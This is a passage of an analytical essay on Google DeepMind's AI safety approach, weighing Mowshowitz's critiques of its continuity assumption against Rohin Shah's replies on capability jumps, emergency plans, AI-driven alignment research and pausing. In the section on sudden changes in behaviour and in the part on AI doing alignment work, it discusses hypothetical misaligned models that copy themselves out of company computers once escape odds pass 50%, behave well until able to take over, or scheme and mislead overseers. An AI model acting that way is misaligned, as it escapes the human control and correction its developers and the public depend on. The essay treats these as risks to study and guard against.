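Mowshowitz says that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly discontinuous jumps, at least to outsiders. A member of the paper's team replied online that these releases were well within the paper's definition of continuity, and that its approach is meant to handle larger jumps. A new model can look like a leap to its users even if its developer saw it improve gradually.

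This is a fair answer for a company that tests its own models. It is less reassuring about defences that depend on other people, who usually see only the released models. One such defence is repairing vulnerable software before criminals can use AI to attack it.

Mowshowitz also asks how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily the company relies on it. The reply about GPT-4 helps a little, because it means that steps of that size don't break the assumption. But without a figure for general capability, it is unclear whether a model that went in one step from helping with AI research to doing most of it would break it.

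Mowshowitz expects more jumps in AI progress once feedback loops begin, with much bigger effects on society. Shah and colleagues reject this because they count automated research as an input. They accept his other prediction, that some technically continuous progress will not feel continuous.

Shah defended this view in an interview with Rob Wiblin published in June 2026, speaking for himself and not for Google. He thought an unexpected leap in capability was "pretty unlikely". Even in an intelligence explosion, he expected a developer to have a decent idea of how much progress a given amount of computation and labour would bring.

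Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Shah asks whether a developer can forecast its next model, while Mowshowitz asks what the change will be like for everyone else. Both could be right, in which case people outside the company would have to rely on it to share its forecasts.

### Whether the loop would start gradually

Shah also gave Wiblin reasons to expect a less abrupt acceleration than many people fear. He thinks the first AI systems that can automate AI research may cost more than the people they replace, because they would make up for poor judgement by reasoning at enormous length and exploring many dead ends. The acceleration would start only as the systems became cheaper than people.

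Suppose an automated researcher at first costs twice as much as a person, and its cost halves every six months. It would match a person's cost after six months and fall to a tenth of it a little over two years from the start. Research effort could then grow over years instead of suddenly. Shah thought even reaching the starting point might take about a decade.

He also distinguishes better tools from additional researchers. In his view, an AI system that writes excellent code but contributes few new ideas is more like a microscope than a scientist. He guesses that chip designers are ten times as productive as they were two decades ago, yet progress in chips didn't accelerate. By this reasoning, a large rise in AI researchers' productivity would be weak evidence that an intelligence explosion had started.

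When Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, Shah wanted to judge the question by whether AI capabilities were accelerating, and said that the scale he had helped to develop showed roughly linear progress. Epoch's index and METR's study of Anthropic have since pointed to an acceleration. Still, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger gain in productivity than METR found in the pace of progress, as Shah would expect.

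### Sudden changes in behaviour

Google DeepMind has more trouble answering Mowshowitz's objection about AI behaviour. He expects AI systems to start acting differently when gradual improvement makes a new strategy worthwhile. The risk could rise smoothly for years, and the harm could still come all at once.

Suppose a misaligned model would try to copy itself out of the company's computers only if it had more than a 50% chance of succeeding. If four successive models have chances of 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%, the first three never try. The fourth tries at the first opportunity, although the chance of success rose by the same 15 points as between earlier models.

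Shah and colleagues argue that thresholds rarely cause large jumps in capability, but their argument doesn't cover a model that behaves differently because its odds of success have improved.

In his interview with Wiblin, Shah accepted much of this criticism. He said a model's tendency to do harm could change significantly between versions, because small changes in post-training can have large effects. He also acknowledged an AI system might behave well until it had enough power to succeed. Safety methods developed on weaker models would then have to work on a model that could take over. He still thinks researchers can make progress beforehand on many of the underlying problems, such as how to judge work that people struggle to follow.

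Shah's first concession limits the use of a safety buffer. He argues that a company doesn't need to test every model for dangerous capabilities just before release, because a model is unlikely to be far more capable than the one it tested a month earlier. He doesn't apply this to behaviour, and says the company has to test the new model itself if the safety case depends on the model not being inclined to do harm.

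Google DeepMind's framework calls for a full reassessment of an updated model when its capabilities improve, so a change in post-training that made the model more dangerous but no more capable might not trigger one. Shah says the company tests for harmful behaviour before every launch, but that these tests mostly cover present-day problems, such as whether a model will incite violence.

### Foreseeing a problem without time to solve it

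Mowshowitz also disputes that continuity justifies postponing research on some risks. He argues that even if those risks don't take Google DeepMind by surprise, it can't safely wait, because progress can be continuous and expected and still be "remarkably fast".

This criticism applies even if both of Google DeepMind's assumptions are true, because acceleration shortens the time each step in scale takes. In the earlier worked example, looking three doublings of research input ahead gives 26 months' warning at the start, nine months by the fourth doubling, and only three by the seventh. A two-year research project would finish in time only if it started in the first few months, before most of the acceleration.

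Planning a fixed number of years ahead causes the opposite problem. Shah told Wiblin that he usually looks three months to five years ahead, depending on the subject. The doublings in the worked example take less than 40 months in total, so a five-year plan made at the start would have to cover the whole acceleration. Shah thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have identified every problem that superintelligence might bring, but the faster progress becomes, the more of those problems fall within his five years.

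Shah and colleagues leave longer-term research out of their plan, though they acknowledge that their approach would be stronger if it covered more of the future. Mowshowitz agrees that Google needn't do everything, but he thinks it would be a major mistake if everyone reasoned this way. He doubts universities will fill the gap, because he thinks they are too slow and have too few resources.

Mowshowitz goes too far when he lists recursive improvement, along with goal drift and superintelligence, among the subjects the paper puts off. Shah and colleagues put off only some forms of recursive improvement and do cover AI systems that carry out ordinary research. His complaint about timing still applies to new dangers that such research might create, which the paper leaves for later.

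Mowshowitz points to another assumption in the paper, that dangerous capabilities will first appear in frontier models built by centralised developers. Shah and colleagues concede that this may stop being true. People might instead produce a dangerous system by combining several components that are each easy to copy. Safeguards on one component would then do little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them. A company monitoring its own inputs might not anticipate such a system, even if its own models were improving smoothly.

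### A plan for an emergency

Mowshowitz wants Google DeepMind to decide in advance what it would do if an experiment suddenly produced a huge jump in AI capabilities. He accepts that an emergency plan can't be as detailed as the main one, but he thinks the company must establish who may raise the alarm, when they should do so, and what happens next. He wants firm commitments because the company would have little time and would face strong pressure to carry on.

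Shah and colleagues allow for emergency efforts after a surprise, but that doesn't answer Mowshowitz's questions about who would order them and what they would involve.

Shah partly answered Wiblin, saying that if he thinks something is wrong, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who can pass on a recommendation not to launch the model. His team's role is advisory, and if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with the team, Pichai's decision stands.

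This works if everyone has time to consider the evidence. In the worked example, a model would gain less than half a point during a two-week discussion in the first doubling, but nearly seven points in the ninth. A standing agreement to pause during the discussion would remove most of that problem.

Shah opposes binding commitments of this general kind because research keeps changing what the best action is. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to training data so that AI could help with alignment research. Many would now remove it, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to avoid safeguards. A company that had promised to add it would now have to follow a bad policy or break its promise. Shah also thinks companies can easily get out of such promises.

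His example is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique, but a weaker one against the kind of procedure Mowshowitz wants, since a company can decide who may halt a training run without knowing which research will turn out best. Shah prefers checks by outside auditors with detailed access to the company, and he liked Wiblin's comparison with central banks, whose experts constantly monitor commercial banks. Auditors could be better than a written rule for handling unforeseen situations, but during a sudden jump they would need the power to act quickly.

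### AI doing the alignment work

Mowshowitz regards bootstrapping as the core of the plan. He says people worried about AI safety once hoped above all to avoid asking AI to do their "alignment homework", because it requires a very well-aligned and capable system. He thinks the task is just as hard now, but sees few practical alternatives. He also expects somebody to use a model without being confident that it is aligned.

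Shah rejects this description of Google DeepMind's approach. In an online discussion, he compared using AI for safety research to hiring more staff. He said there is a lot of work to do and competent help is welcome, though some recruits may be disruptive or do bad work that looks good. He also pointed out that automated research appears among the paper's background assumptions and is hardly a theme of its misalignment chapter.

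One reply extended the comparison to an organisation that hires ten thousand copies of one person, who thinks fifty times as fast as everyone else, and puts some of the copies in charge of recruitment. A single bad choice could then spread through the whole organisation. Shah answered that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers, and that developers have far better ways to correct and control AI than employers have with people. He agreed that the evidence so far is little reassurance about scheming, because current systems aren't capable enough.

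The comparison with hiring is reasonable while people still direct the research and check the results. It weakens as AI takes over those tasks, and Shah and colleagues themselves expect AI to do the vast majority of safety work eventually. Shah's objection therefore describes what the company does today better than what it would do late in an acceleration.

Shah told Wiblin that the company needs little special preparation for that stage. He thinks most alignment research is finding problems in current or upcoming models and fixing them with ordinary machine learning, and that this is so similar to capability research that an AI system that can speed up one should also speed up the other, provided the company devotes enough computation to it. Bowkis and colleagues dispute that the two kinds of research are so similar.

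Shah expects technical safety research to keep pace with AI improvement, but he thinks governance may not, because it requires different skills from machine learning and many people in government may not want to use AI even if it could help. He said that speeding up governance was one of the two things he would work on if he changed careers.

Mowshowitz also doubts whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, even with AI assistance. He suggests testing this now with human judges who lack the relevant skills. For instance, people who have never learned to code could use AI to evaluate code, and researchers could vary the judges' skill to imitate a larger or smaller capability gap. The debate experiments with weaker AI judges use a similar idea. Testing unskilled people would also show how long they need, which matters if human supervisors are to keep up with accelerating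 research.

### Whether it is a plan, and when to pause

Shah avoids calling the paper a plan because he thinks people in AI safety expect too much of anything called one. In a 2026 discussion, a commenter objected that the paper gives no estimate of how likely amplified oversight is to fail. The commenter also could not find out what Google DeepMind would do if it failed, or whether it would by then be too late for the world to pause AI development.

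Shah replied that people outside AI safety don't usually expect a plan to include an estimate of its chance of failure. He gave the example of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which he didn't think had discussed what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked. The commenter answered that everyone could see that the nuclear arms race would continue if that plan failed, but that it is much less clear what would follow if amplified oversight failed.

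The missing fallback matters more than the name, although Shah described one to Wiblin in general terms. If the company wasn't ready for the problems it expected over the next few months, it might slow down, pause, or appeal to governments. He thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is that people disagree about whether AI will take over. So he would check whether each further step in scale was safe, and use any evidence of danger to persuade people.

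Good evidence would make a pause easier to agree on, but governments would need time to assess it and negotiate. If AI progress accelerates, the evidence might arrive only months before the danger. Preparing for a pause in advance, for example by agreeing on how countries would verify it, would not require anyone to accept now that a pause is necessary.

### What the company's leaders will pay for

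Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that rates AI companies on safety. Shah called it his favourite. Commenting on the paper in 2025, Stein-Perlman welcomed its focus on measures that a company could introduce quickly. But he thought safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended less on better plans from their safety teams than on whether their leaders would accept moderately burdensome measures.

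Shah's account to Wiblin partly supports this. He thinks the company's leaders do care about safety, and he rejects the idea that his team should treat them as opponents. But he says a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage another. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. It can update filters outside the model more quickly, but those can't solve every problem.

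Automated safety research would not remove this limit by itself. If AI found a hundred useful safeguards in a month and Google DeepMind could add only three to its next model, the other 97 would have to wait. To keep pace, the company would also have to test and install safeguards faster, or delay the model.

Some readers suspected that Google DeepMind had chosen the continuity assumption for convenience, since it lets the company keep building more capable models while it studies the risks. One replied that the assumption was reasonable but not certain enough to support a safety case. That reader took it to mean roughly that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, which Google DeepMind does not assume.

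Shah and colleagues give evidence for their assumption, and its convenience doesn't make it false. But that convenience is a reason for outsiders to check the evidence and to see what the company does when safety would require an expensive delay. If Stein-Perlman is right, the stop that Albanie described to Filan depends mainly on people outside the safety team.
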